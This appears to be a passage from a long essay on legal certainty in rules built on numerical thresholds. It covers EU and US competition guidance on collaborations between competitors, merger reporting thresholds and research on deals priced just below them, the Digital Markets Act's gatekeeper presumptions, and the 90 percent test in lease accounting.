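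| A tells C, who tells B | liable if it agreed to this with C, or knew and accepted the risk | liable if it requested or accepted the information and acted on it |

In the last two situations, authorities can again presume that B used the information unless it distances itself or reports what happened.

If B instead reports the email on the day it arrives, the presumption against B no longer applies, so the example still gives B a fairly firm answer. A's position becomes less certain, because a concerted practice requires at least two companies. The Commission says only that A's liability would then depend on whether an authority can establish that there was one.

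In a harder variation, A sends its planned fares to C, whose pricing software B also uses, and the software uses A's fares to recommend fares to B. If A knew that B was a customer but assumed that C kept the two companies' data apart, it is unclear whether A accepted the risk. A's lawyer would have to consider what A had been told and what it should have asked.

The table also starts from information that is already commercially sensitive, but whether information is sensitive is often in doubt. HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) lists the level of detail among the key factors. Next summer's fare for each sailing is plainly sensitive, while an industry-wide average from ten years ago almost certainly is not. Last month's average fare on a route with two operators is harder to judge because, although it is an aggregate, each company can use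 its own fares to work out its rival's.

The Commission suggests ways to make an exchange of information less sensitive, such as sharing data less often or giving it to a trustee or a separate "clean team". These steps reduce the danger to competition, much as encrypting files reduces the danger from a data breach.

### Market shares and what they are shares of

The EU also uses market-share limits. A block exemption is a regulation that exempts a whole class of agreements from Article 101, and it binds courts as well as the Commission. The one for joint research and development covers companies that already compete if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The one for specialisation agreements, in which companies share out or combine production, sets the limit at 20 percent. In a separate notice, the Commission treats agreements between rivals with a combined share of up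 to 10 percent as too small to restrict competition appreciably. None of these safe harbours protects price-fixing. Companies above the limits have not necessarily broken the law, but the two-step test applies to their agreements.

The percentages look precise, but someone has to decide what belongs in the market. Take two invented makers of heat pumps that want to do research together:

| Possible market | Total sales | The two companies' sales | Combined share |
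|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pumps for flats | €300 million | €150 million | 50 percent |
| All home heat pumps | €800 million | €240 million | 30 percent |
| All home heating, including gas boilers | €4,000 million | €240 million | 6 percent |

The companies are under the 25 percent limit only if gas boilers and heat pumps belong to the same market. That depends on whether enough customers would buy a boiler instead if heat pumps became slightly more expensive, which economists can dispute. A company cannot easily hold its market share at 24.9 percent, so this limit is harder to game than one based on weight or headcount. But a company can argue for a wider market, and an authority may reject that argument years later.

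New technology adds another difficulty because two companies may plan research together before either sells anything. The Commission counts a company as a potential competitor if it would probably enter the market within "a short period of time" without the agreement. The two block exemptions define that period as no more than three years, but the companies still have to predict what they would have done on their own.

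### Longer guidelines and few letters

In May 2021 the Commission published an evaluation that found the previous block exemptions and the 2011 Guidelines useful, according to a press release that IEU Monitoring republished. But Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines* describes structural changes meant to address concerns that the text was unclear and difficult to interpret. A finding that guidance is useful is modest evidence of legal certainty, because it does not show whether two lawyers who read the same example would give the same advice.

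The revised Guidelines grew from 72 pages to 167, by JD Supra's count, and include a new 21-page chapter on sustainability agreements (*The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules*, Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023). The added chapters cover more questions, but companies must also work out which one applies. When two companies plan to research a product and then make it together, the research chapter generally applies if joint production depends on the research succeeding. If they would have produced together anyway, the production chapter applies. A company must now predict its own conduct to know which guidance to read, which is a small example of John Braithwaite's concern about adding rules.

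Companies with a novel or unresolved question can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, but they have rarely obtained one. In July 2025 the Commission issued two, one to port terminal operators that wanted to buy electric equipment jointly and one to a car industry group that wanted to negotiate patent licences together. A company may well hesitate to ask, because it has to describe its agreement to the body that could fine it.

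### Ten American hypotheticals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice both enforce US federal competition law. Their joint *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) ended with ten worked hypotheticals. American courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning that they don't examine the agreements' effects. They judge the others under the "rule of reason", which means deciding whether the agreement harms competition overall.

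In Example 4, two start-ups with competing network software have trouble selling it. They set up a joint company, NET-FIRM, to market both products, and they agree on the prices. The agencies said this agreement might be illegal *per se*, unless it was reasonably necessary to a real combination of the start-ups' activities that benefited consumers. Example 8 keeps the joint company but lets each start-up set its own price, and in that case the agencies would have dropped the matter.

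The Data Protection Board's ransomware cases had no pair like this, in which one contract clause changes the answer. Example 8 also adds a second fact, that NET-FIRM sends both start-ups summaries of customer feedback on network software. But sharing information makes the arrangement slightly riskier, so it cannot explain the more lenient result.

A case between the two is still open to argument. Suppose NET-FIRM recommends prices, and the start-ups are free to refuse them but almost never do. Their lawyer would point to the freedom to refuse, as in Example 8. The agencies could answer that in Example 8, nothing in the companies' later conduct suggested joint pricing.

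Only three of the ten hypotheticals indicate whether the agencies would act. The agencies would probably challenge two carburettor makers that divide up model years, and three battery makers that suppress a better battery. They would not challenge the start-ups that set their own prices. The other seven hypotheticals explain a step in the analysis, such as which cost savings count as benefits. A company could learn from the hypotheticals how the agencies think, but often could not tell what they would decide.

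The guidelines also contained a numerical safety zone. The agencies would not challenge a collaboration, except in extraordinary circumstances, if the participants and their venture together held no more than 20 percent of each market it might affect. Two companies with 6 percent each and a venture with 3 percent have 15 percent in total, so they are inside the zone. If a third company with 6 percent joins, the total rises to 21 percent and they are outside it. The safety zone was weaker than a European block exemption because it did not bind courts, and the U.S. Department of Justice has acknowledged that the agencies could still challenge conduct inside a safety zone.

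Companies could also lose a favourable assessment as they grew. In Example 3, 25 small and mid-sized banks start a cash machine network and promise not to join any other. Ten years later, the network has 900 banks and 60 percent of the machines in one area, and fees have risen rapidly. The agencies would judge the promise by its current effects, while considering what members had invested in reliance on it.

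### The withdrawal of December 2024

On 11 December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 for the withdrawal, as Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported. The agencies argued that courts had decided important cases since 2000, that the guidelines relied on outdated or withdrawn policy statements and did not account for artificial intelligence or algorithmic pricing, and that the safe harbours had no basis in the statutes. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024) added that businesses could mistakenly rely on flawed guidance if the FTC left it in place.

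Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, replied that the decision left businesses "grasping in the dark". Bedoya had pointed out that they could still read the statutes and the cases, but Holyoak answered that this assumed every business had an antitrust lawyer "on speed dial". Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that the FTC should revisit its guidance from time to time but objected to its doing so 40 days before a new president took office.

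The agencies' reasons for withdrawing the guidance vary in strength. Vinson & Elkins' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Longstanding Competitor Collaborations Guidance* calls the argument from newer cases debatable because the agencies did not explain how those cases had changed the law. The guidance did not cover algorithmic pricing, which was a real gap, but that was a better reason to add examples than to withdraw the existing ones.

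Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and in February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. The FTC admitted in its announcement that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance in an important area. The agencies took comments until 21 May. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) urged them to keep the old text's key themes, while TechFreedom (2026) proposed new wording on competition through innovation. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still working on the update in July. They had not published a replacement by early December.

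The law stayed the same throughout this period. Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the agencies cautioned that the withdrawal did not change how they would scrutinise collaborations. Companies lost a prediction of what the agencies would do, and how much they lost depended on which part of the guidance they had used. Lawyers can still reason from the carburettor and battery examples because these rest on the courts' rule against agreements to limit output. The 20 percent safety zone rested only on the agencies' promise, so although a venture with 15 percent of its market is probably still at low risk, its lawyer now has to argue that from the case law.

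In 2023 the agencies had already withdrawn safe harbours for sharing information between competitors. Many companies had tailored their data analytics to those safe harbours, according to ArentFox Schiff. The EU's block exemptions are a more secure basis for such investment because they run for 12 years from July 2023, although the Commission can withdraw the benefit from a particular agreement.

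### An agreement to slow down AI

AI developers are among the companies that could use such guidance. In October 2026, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown in development. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) had already discussed a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security risks.

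The old hypothetical about batteries, Example 7, is a fairly close parallel. Three producers can each make a torch battery that lasts 100 years, but expect lower total profits if all of them sell it. They agree to keep using a copper part that the new battery cannot contain. The agencies would probably have challenged this as illegal *per se*.

In the battery example, the agencies reasoned that the producers had combined no business activity and had simply agreed not to make something. The same would be true of AI developers that agreed to delay their models and did nothing else together. A developer's lawyer would say that the battery makers were protecting their profits, whereas the developers want to prevent harm, but the agencies' reasoning did not depend on the profit motive. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the agencies also rejected any defence that treats competition itself as unreasonable.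 A bare agreement to slow down would therefore be risky, while a joint programme of safety research would have better prospects.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of competition law experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Some suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily when technology changes. Developers may also see that as a drawback, since the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaborations among competitors in December 2024.

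Another panellist suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law. The EU has a safe harbour for standards that uses no numerical thresholds. A standard will generally not restrict competition if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access is available on fair terms. A voluntary safety standard could meet these conditions, but a pause that bound its members would fail the third, so they would have to defend it under the two-step test. Government encouragement would not exempt them, because Article 101 ceases to apply only where the law requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete.

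## Competition law: numerical thresholds for mergers and large platforms

Companies can dispute market shares at length because the shares depend on how the market is defined. Merger laws mostly postpone that dispute by starting with a number that companies can read from a contract or a set of accounts. The main number is the value of the deal in the United States and turnover in the EU. It determines whether the companies must report the merger and wait before completing it, not whether the merger is lawful.

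### The American reporting threshold

Before 1976, American companies could complete a merger and litigate afterwards. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge lasted 17 years, as Stapp recounts in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019). The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning larger deals to notify both the FTC and the Department of Justice and usually wait 30 days before merging. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information.

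Congress first set the threshold at $15 million and did not index it, so inflation brought smaller and smaller businesses under the law. In February 2001 the threshold rose to $50 million, and since 2005 it has followed gross national product. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) set it at $133.9 million from 17 February 2026. For deals between that figure and $535.5 million, the law applies only if the companies are also large enough, usually meaning that one has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the companies' size does not matter.

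The threshold is adjusted each year to track the size of the economy, so Congress does not have to vote again to keep it current. But the size of the economy has little to do with whether a merger of a given size does harm.

### Staying under the threshold lawfully

Under Rule 801.90, the agencies must disregard any device used to avoid the Act and judge the substance of the deal. In 2016 Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical subsidiary to Canon before its financial year ended, which left no time for a review. A newly created company bought all the subsidiary's voting shares for $900. Canon paid about $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options to take control later, and did not file until it was about to exercise the options. Formally, neither purchase was reportable. The agencies alleged that Canon had really bought the subsidiary at the start, and Canon and Toshiba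 paid $2.5 million each to settle.

The rule doesn't prohibit companies from staying below the threshold. FTC staff explained after the Canon case that buying shares for less than the threshold amount breaks no rule, even if the buyer intends to avoid review, because the substance of the purchase matches its form. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that agree on a price just below the threshold specifically to avoid filing.

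Suppose an owner could get $135 million for a business but accepts $133 million to save time and legal fees. That deal is lawful and exempt. If the buyer also pays the owner $2 million for consulting work that nobody expects the owner to do, the agencies could argue that the real price was $135 million.

Companies can also avoid filing by choosing a kind of deal that the threshold doesn't cover. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, and many of Groq's key employees moved to Nvidia. The FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the Act, and hiring staff is not an acquisition, so Nvidia filed nothing even though the price was roughly 150 times the threshold. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that this might violate Rule 801.90. HSF Kramer disagrees,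 arguing that the deal did not disguise a purchase of the company because Groq continued to operate and could license its technology to others. On that view, changing the threshold would not affect such deals.

### What happened when small mergers became exempt

The change of 2001 gave economists an unusual chance to see how companies respond to a threshold. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied more than 57,000 mergers completed between 1994 and 2011, using a commercial database of deals and the agencies' own annual reports. "Newly exempt" deals are those that companies would have had to report before 2001 but not afterwards. Larger deals were reportable throughout. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) gives these yearly averages, leaving out 2001 itself:

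| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Larger deals: notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
| Larger deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |

The agencies could still investigate exempt mergers but, unsurprisingly, rarely did so once they stopped receiving notifications. Wollmann's more important question was whether companies attempted mergers they would otherwise have avoided.

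A simple count can't answer that, because the merger boom of the late 1990s ended at about the same time. Wollmann therefore compared mergers between competitors, which had most to fear from a review, with other mergers. One version of the calculation uses only deals worth up to $150 million:

1. Among newly exempt deals, mergers between competitors rose by 293 a year relative to other mergers.
2. Among larger deals, which companies still had to report, they rose by 58 a year relative to other mergers.
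3. The difference, 235 a year, is the estimated effect of the exemption.

The main estimate, which included very large deals in the comparison, was 324 extra mergers between competitors each year. The estimate fell to 241 when Wollmann left out software, an industry with many such deals. The number depends on the comparison, but the effect is large in each version. The method assumes that nothing else after 2001 encouraged small competitors in particular to merge.

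Stapp accepts that raising the threshold increased merger activity but objects to calling the result harmful. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and these codes are often far broader than the markets that antitrust authorities use. Two funeral homes a thousand kilometres apart share a code but don't compete for customers. Wollmann acknowledged that the data were not sufficient to weigh the harm from the extra mergers against the benefits of exempting them, such as lower legal costs and more time for the agencies to work on other cases.

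The study also left out deals with undisclosed prices, which made up about 60 percent of a similar sample. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann examined these deals and found that mergers between competitors had risen among them too. Companies became less likely to publish prices after 2001, which makes sense if they feared that an announcement would alert the agencies to a merger they did not have to report. The threshold therefore affected the information available to the public as well as to the government.

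Better evidence of harm comes from *How to Get Away with Merger*, in which Wollmann studied American kidney dialysis. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they choose nearby facilities. A local market might contain only two, each worth $3 million to $5 million, and one could buy the other for a price far below the threshold. About 4,000 facilities changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only around half of the changes. When a purchase would have left a market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer sell the facility in nearly 90 percent of reportable cases but almost never in exempt ones.

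After exempt purchases that greatly increased local concentration, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, while hospitalisation rose by 4 points from 64 percent. Wollmann estimated that making all dialysis mergers reportable would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the agencies $10 million. The cost figure excludes what companies would have spent on filing, and dialysis is an extreme case because its markets are so local. Still, the threshold was under-inclusive for dialysis because it measured a deal against the national economy, whereas the harm depended on how many other facilities a patient could reach.

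### How economists measure bunching

None of the dialysis companies had to adjust a price to be exempt. To find companies that do, economists look for bunching. They sort deals by value, draw a smooth curve through the counts some distance from the threshold, and use it to estimate how many deals would have been close to the threshold if the threshold did not exist. Here is an invented example with a threshold of $100 million:

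| Deal value | Expected from the curve | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| $85–90 million | 110 | 109 |
| $90–95 million | 105 | 106 |
| $95–100 million | 100 | 140 |
| $100–105 million | 95 | 70 |
| $105–110 million | 90 | 91 |

There are 40 more deals than expected (40 percent more) just below the reporting threshold, and 25 fewer than expected just above it. Some buyers and sellers probably lowered their price to get below the threshold. The remaining 15 extra deals could be ones that would otherwise have been priced much higher, or ones that nobody would have attempted if they had to report them.

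Deals can also bunch at a threshold innocently, because people like to agree on round numbers. Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but also 200 at exactly $45 million and 142 at exactly $55 million. This was one reason Wollmann did not look for bunching at the 2001 threshold. Yearly indexing makes bunching easier to interpret, because it moves the threshold to figures such as $84.4 million that nobody would otherwise choose.

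*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40 percent more American deals than expected just below the threshold from 2001 to 2019. The researchers' 2021 summary of an earlier version, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the cluster moved with the threshold each year. It did not appear at the following year's threshold, or among hotel and property deals, which are exempt whatever their size. A Financial Forum article on a master's thesis reports the same bunching among nearly 10,000 deals from 2004 to 2023.

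The contracts suggest how companies kept the price down. Deals just below the threshold mostly involved privately owned targets, and buyers paid less for them relative to comparable deals. These deals more often included earn-outs, which are later payments that depend on how the business performs and leave room for judgment about the deal's current value. The target's chief executive was more likely to get a job with the buyer. An owner might well accept a lower price in return for such terms. Outsiders can't easily tell a genuine discount from a payment the parties have moved out of the price, and Rule 801.90 treats the two very differently.

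After these deals, share prices and profit margins rose for the buyers and their competitors, and so did the prices of products they had in common. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* reports no such increases after similar deals that went through review. The product prices came from retail, so they are weak evidence about other industries. Competitors' share prices are indirect evidence, but still informative, because a merger that only made the buyer more efficient should hurt its competitors.

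### Gaming or the exemption itself?

A company that prices a deal at $99 million to avoid a $100 million threshold is gaming it, while two competitors that merge for $30 million are simply using the exemption. Looking for bunching just below the threshold can detect only the first. Wollmann's method counts every extra merger below the threshold, so it can't be used to determine how many of them involved gaming.

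Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, separated the two by studying deals between companies listed on a stock exchange. A listed company has a public share price and its shareholders vote on the sale, so nobody can easily understate its value. They found no bunching among these deals but did find it among deals for private companies. They then compared 104 mergers up to $10 million below the threshold with 97 up to $10 million above it.

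The unreported mergers still had worse results. The merged companies cut research, patenting and investment more than companies whose mergers had been reviewed, and their competitors became more profitable. Sellers below the threshold also received a premium over the share price that was 8.5 percentage points higher, whereas one would expect a lower premium if they had accepted a low price to stay under it. With only 201 deals, the study could have missed a modest amount of bunching, and a company might cut research because a merger has removed duplicate work. But if the result holds, preventing companies from gaming the threshold would leave much of the problem in place, because the exemption itself lets harmful deals through.

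Bunching just below the threshold does not prove gaming because, as Aggarwal and Baxamusa point out, review might stop some deals above the threshold, or buyers might look for smaller targets. A buyer that picks a smaller company has changed its behavior, and the merger may be less harmful. The contract terms that Kepler and colleagues found are therefore an important part of their case.

### Europe's attempt to review deals below its thresholds

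The main EU test for mergers requires the companies to have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them to have more than €250 million each in the EU. National laws mostly use lower turnover figures. Turnover tests are easy to apply, but they miss expensive purchases of start-ups with few or no sales. To cover such deals, Germany and Austria added thresholds in 2017 based on transaction value, set at €400 million in Germany and €200 million in Austria.

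The European Commission instead reinterpreted a power it already had. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to examine a merger below the EU thresholds. It originally helped countries that had no merger law of their own. In March 2021 the Commission published guidance that encouraged national authorities to refer deals even if they also fell below national thresholds.

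The test case was a deal by Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, to buy Grail for about $8 billion. Grail was developing a blood test to detect many cancers early and had no sales in Europe. The deal met no threshold at EU level or in any member state, but the Commission accepted referrals from Belgium, France, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway in April 2021. Illumina completed the purchase during the review. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022, fined Illumina €432 million for not waiting, and ordered it to sell Grail.

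On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decisions to accept the referrals of the Illumina-Grail merger. According to the Court's press release, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), national authorities cannot refer a deal that they have no power to review under their own law, and the Commission may not encourage or accept such referrals. *Illumina's EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers' rights* (McNelis, Crofts and Hirst, 2024) quotes the Court's view that companies in a merger must be guaranteed "effectiveness, predictability and legal certainty". A turnover threshold can't guarantee these if an authority may call for a review of any deal below it.

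The judgment came too late to save the deal, because Illumina had already sold Grail in June 2024 (Wilson Sonsini, *Illumina/Grail*). The Commission was reasonably concerned about deals below the EU thresholds. A 2021 evaluation, which Commissioner Margrethe Vestager cited in a statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), found that some of these deals could harm competition. The Court did not deny this, but left it to lawmakers to change the thresholds.

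Member states can still reach smaller deals by giving their authorities call-in powers, which let them demand notification of deals below the normal thresholds. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU Decision in Illumina/Grail Case Restores Clarity on Article 22 ECMR Referrals* predicted that the judgment would encourage states to add such powers to national law, and Mondaq's *The EU Court of Justice's Judgment in Illumina/Grail* reported that more and more states were doing so. Italy's authority has had this power since 2022. It can call in a deal up to six months after completion if the companies meet one of several lower turnover tests and the deal appears to pose a concrete risk to competition. Denmark added a similar power in July 2024.

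In October 2024 Italy used its power to call in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages the use of AI chips, and referred the deal to the Commission. The Commission approved it without conditions in December, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court. This route gives companies somewhat more certainty than the Commission's 2021 policy did, because a national statute specifies which deals an authority can call in and by when. But for deals below the ordinary threshold, the test is still vague, and companies have to guess whether the authority will see a risk.

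### Platforms that the law presumes to be gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that has applied since May 2023, combines a numerical threshold with a vague test. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that control services through which other businesses reach their customers. A gatekeeper must, for example, let users remove preinstalled apps, and must not rank its own products above competitors' products.

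The law defines a gatekeeper in words. The company must have a significant impact on the EU market, its service must be an important gateway between businesses and users, and its position must be entrenched and durable, or likely to become so. The DMA then presumes that a company meets all three conditions if it passes these numerical tests:

| What the law cares about | Number that triggers the presumption |
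|---|---|
| Significant impact | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway | at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched position | the same user numbers in each of the last three years |

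A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to decide whether it is a gatekeeper. The company can argue that, exceptionally, it is not one despite the numbers. The Commission can reject these arguments at once if they don't "manifestly" call the presumption into question, or open an investigation that should take about five months if they do. It disregards arguments about market definition and efficiency, so companies can't start the sort of dispute that the heat pump makers had about gas boilers. The AI Act's compute presumption takes a similar form.

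In September 2023 the Commission designated six companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, for 22 services. Booking followed in May 2024. The main rebuttals had these results:

| Service | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung Internet Browser | accepted without an investigation | September 2023 |
| TikTok | rejected | September 2023 |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | accepted after an investigation | February 2024 |
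| TikTok Ads, X Ads | accepted without an investigation | May 2024 |
| X | accepted after an investigation | October 2024 |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | accepted without an investigation | February 2026 |

Most of the services whose rebuttals succeeded had many users but were much smaller than a competitor. Microsoft argued that Bing and Edge were far behind Google's search engine and browser. The Commission concluded that X was not an important gateway for businesses to reach users. A fixed user threshold can cover such services, because 45 million people can use a service that businesses could easily do without. Rebuttals allow the Commission to exclude them.

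### Why TikTok's rebuttal failed

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also argued that it was smaller than its main competitors. It had less than €7.5 billion in EU turnover and met the financial test only through its market value, which it attributed mostly to its business in China. It said TikTok users also used other social networks, so businesses had other ways to reach them. It described TikTok as a challenger rather than an entrenched company because Meta and Alphabet had launched competing short-video services.

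In July 2024 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, rejected ByteDance's challenge. It held that a high worldwide value and many European users could together show that a company was able to make money from those users, even if it had not yet done so. It also found that TikTok had quickly reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram in the EU, and that young people spent more time on it than on other networks. TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, the court said, but had since strengthened its position despite new competition. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice.

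Together, the judgment and the successful rebuttals show that being much smaller than the leader can be enough for a rebuttal to succeed, but being half its size and growing fast is not. They leave unclear whether a company with a quarter of the leader's users and stable numbers would succeed.

### Is Safari one browser or three?

Apple's main argument to the Commission about Safari was that it was three separate browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version had enough users to pass the test. Suppose the three had 60 million, 25 million and 20 million users respectively. If the Commission counted them separately, only the iPhone version would be above the 45 million threshold, and Apple could leave the other two unchanged. All three would be covered if they counted as one service.

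The Commission decided that Safari was one browser because it served the same purpose on every device. It also quoted Apple's marketing, "Same Safari. Different device." Apple similarly argued that its App Store was five separate services, and lost. The DMA forbids companies from splitting a service to avoid the numerical thresholds, but this rule did not settle whether Apple's products had been separate to begin with.

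The European Commission treated the iPad's operating system as separate from the iPhone's. The iPad system had slightly fewer ordinary users than the threshold required, but that number was likely to rise, and it had eleven times the required number of business users. The Commission designated it in April 2024 after an investigation. The Digital Markets Act therefore allows the Commission to include services that fall below a threshold as well as exclude services that meet the thresholds.

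Companies can also lose their designation by changing the service. Meta restricted business sales on Facebook Marketplace, its site for classified advertisements, and in April 2025 the Commission withdrew the designation because the site had had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. The threshold measured how far businesses relied on the site, and fewer of them now did. So although the change looks like an attempt to get below the threshold, it is much closer to encrypting a laptop than to repricing a merger.

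### What the presumption achieved

With the numbers, the Commission could identify the largest companies within months and limit detailed argument to a small set of doubtful services. Rebuttal could succeed, as twelve services in the table escaped designation. But Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and ByteDance remained gatekeepers for other services, so a successful rebuttal only narrowed their duties. Of the companies in the table, only Samsung and X avoided gatekeeper status altogether.

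The Commission's reasoned decisions have also made the vague part of the test clearer over time. A lawyer can compare a new service with Bing or TikTok, much as a hospital can compare a data breach with an example from the Data Protection Board. But these are real cases, available only after a company has gone through the process, and nobody selected them to show the effect of changing a single fact. They also come from companies that can pay for economists and lawyers. A smaller company that crossed a similar threshold might accept duties it could have escaped, because contesting them would cost more than complying.

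## Lease accounting: a 90 percent test and experiments on examples

Accounting researchers can give accountants identical facts, change only the wording of the standard or the example that comes with it, and compare the answers. Economists who study mergers can't rerun a merger under a different law, so they have to infer from deal records why companies stayed below a threshold. Leases are a natural place to start because American standard-setters used percentages to decide a question that their international counterparts decided in words.

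### One question, in numbers and in words

A lease lets one party (the lessee) use an asset that belongs to another (the lessor) in return for payments. A company that leases a machine for nearly all of its working life is in much the same position as one that borrowed money to buy it, unlike a company that rents a van for a weekend. Accountants wanted the company with the long lease to report an asset and a debt on its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes.

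In 1976 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, told lessees to do this if a lease met any one of four tests:

- The lessee becomes the owner by the end of the lease.
- The lessee can buy the asset at a bargain price.
- The lease runs for at least 75 percent of the asset's estimated economic life.
- The minimum payments have a present value of at least 90 percent of the asset's fair value, roughly its market price.

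A lease that met any of these tests was a capital lease. Any other was an operating lease, which the lessee treated as rent. The lessee recorded an expense each year and disclosed the future payments in the notes to its accounts, but showed no asset or debt for the lease.

IAS 17, the international standard at the time, classified leases by whether they transferred "substantially all" the risks and rewards of ownership. Its indicators included a term covering "the major part" of the asset's life and payments worth "substantially all" of the asset's value. The American standard stated nearly the same principle alongside its percentages, which were proxies for it.

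### A lease that lands at 89 percent

Suppose a printing company leases a press worth $1,000,000. The press should last 10 years, and the lease runs for seven, or 70 percent of that time. The company pays rent at the end of each year and could borrow at 8 percent. The present value of a payment is therefore its amount divided by 1.08 once for each year until it is due. Over seven years, each dollar of annual rent has a present value of about $5.21.

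Apart from the press, the company has assets of $2,000,000, debts of $1,000,000 and so equity, the owners' share, of $1,000,000.

| | Rent of $171,000 a year | Rent of $173,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of the rent | $890,000 | $901,000 |
| Share of the press's value | 89.0 percent | 90.1 percent |
| Type of lease | operating | capital |
| Reported assets | $2,000,000 | $2,901,000 |
| Reported debt | $1,000,000 | $1,901,000 |
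| Debt divided by equity | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Although the company uses the same press for the same seven years under either lease, a difference of $2,000 a year in lease payments moves $900,000 of debt on or off its balance sheet. If the company's bank can recall its loan when debt exceeds 1.5 times equity, only the more expensive lease lets the bank do so.

The lessor need not lose the $2,000 either. Under the old standard, rent that depended on future use generally did not count as a minimum payment, so the parties could replace the last $2,000 with a charge per thousand pages. The company could also argue for a higher interest rate. At 8.5 percent instead of 8, the rent of $173,000 comes to 88.6 percent of the press's value, and the lease is an operating lease again. Calculating the percentage therefore takes judgment, even though anyone can compare the result with 90.

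Under the international standard, the company's accountant would have had to decide whether 89 percent was "substantially all". Many accountants would probably have said yes, and one who said no would have had to give a stronger reason than the percentage itself.

### How much debt stayed off the balance sheet

After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress ordered a study of obligations that companies kept off their balance sheets. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, delivered it in June 2005. They wrote that lease terms clustered just short of the bright lines, and that lawyers, banks and accountants had turned the structuring of leases into "an industry unto itself". The clustering resembles the bunching of merger prices, but the claim rests on the staff's experience rather than a count of leases. Their figures came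 from tables of total payments in company filings, which don't show how close each lease came to 90 percent.

The staff estimated that American listed companies had committed about $1.25 trillion in future payments under operating leases. They based this on the 100 largest companies, which reported $195.5 billion, and 100 others drawn at random, which reported $10.5 billion. To cover a population of about 10,100 companies, they in effect multiplied the random sample's figure by about 100, so roughly five-sixths of the total comes from that sample. A few heavy users of leases in the random sample could have changed the total substantially.

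The figure is also a plain sum of future payments, whereas a balance sheet would show their present value. In the staff's illustration, five equal annual payments are worth about 80 percent of their sum at an interest rate of 8 percent, and ten are worth about 67 percent. Applying those percentages would lower the estimate to between $0.8 trillion and $1 trillion. In September 2004, The Wall Street Journal's *How Leases Play A Shadowy Role In Accounting* had put the off-balance-sheet lease obligations of S&P 500 companies at $482 billion, equal to 8 percent of their reported debt.

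Neither total measures gaming, because a three-year office lease is an operating lease on any sensible reading. The industry's marketing is better evidence of motive. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the leasing trade association's website listed "balance-sheet management" second among ten benefits of leasing.

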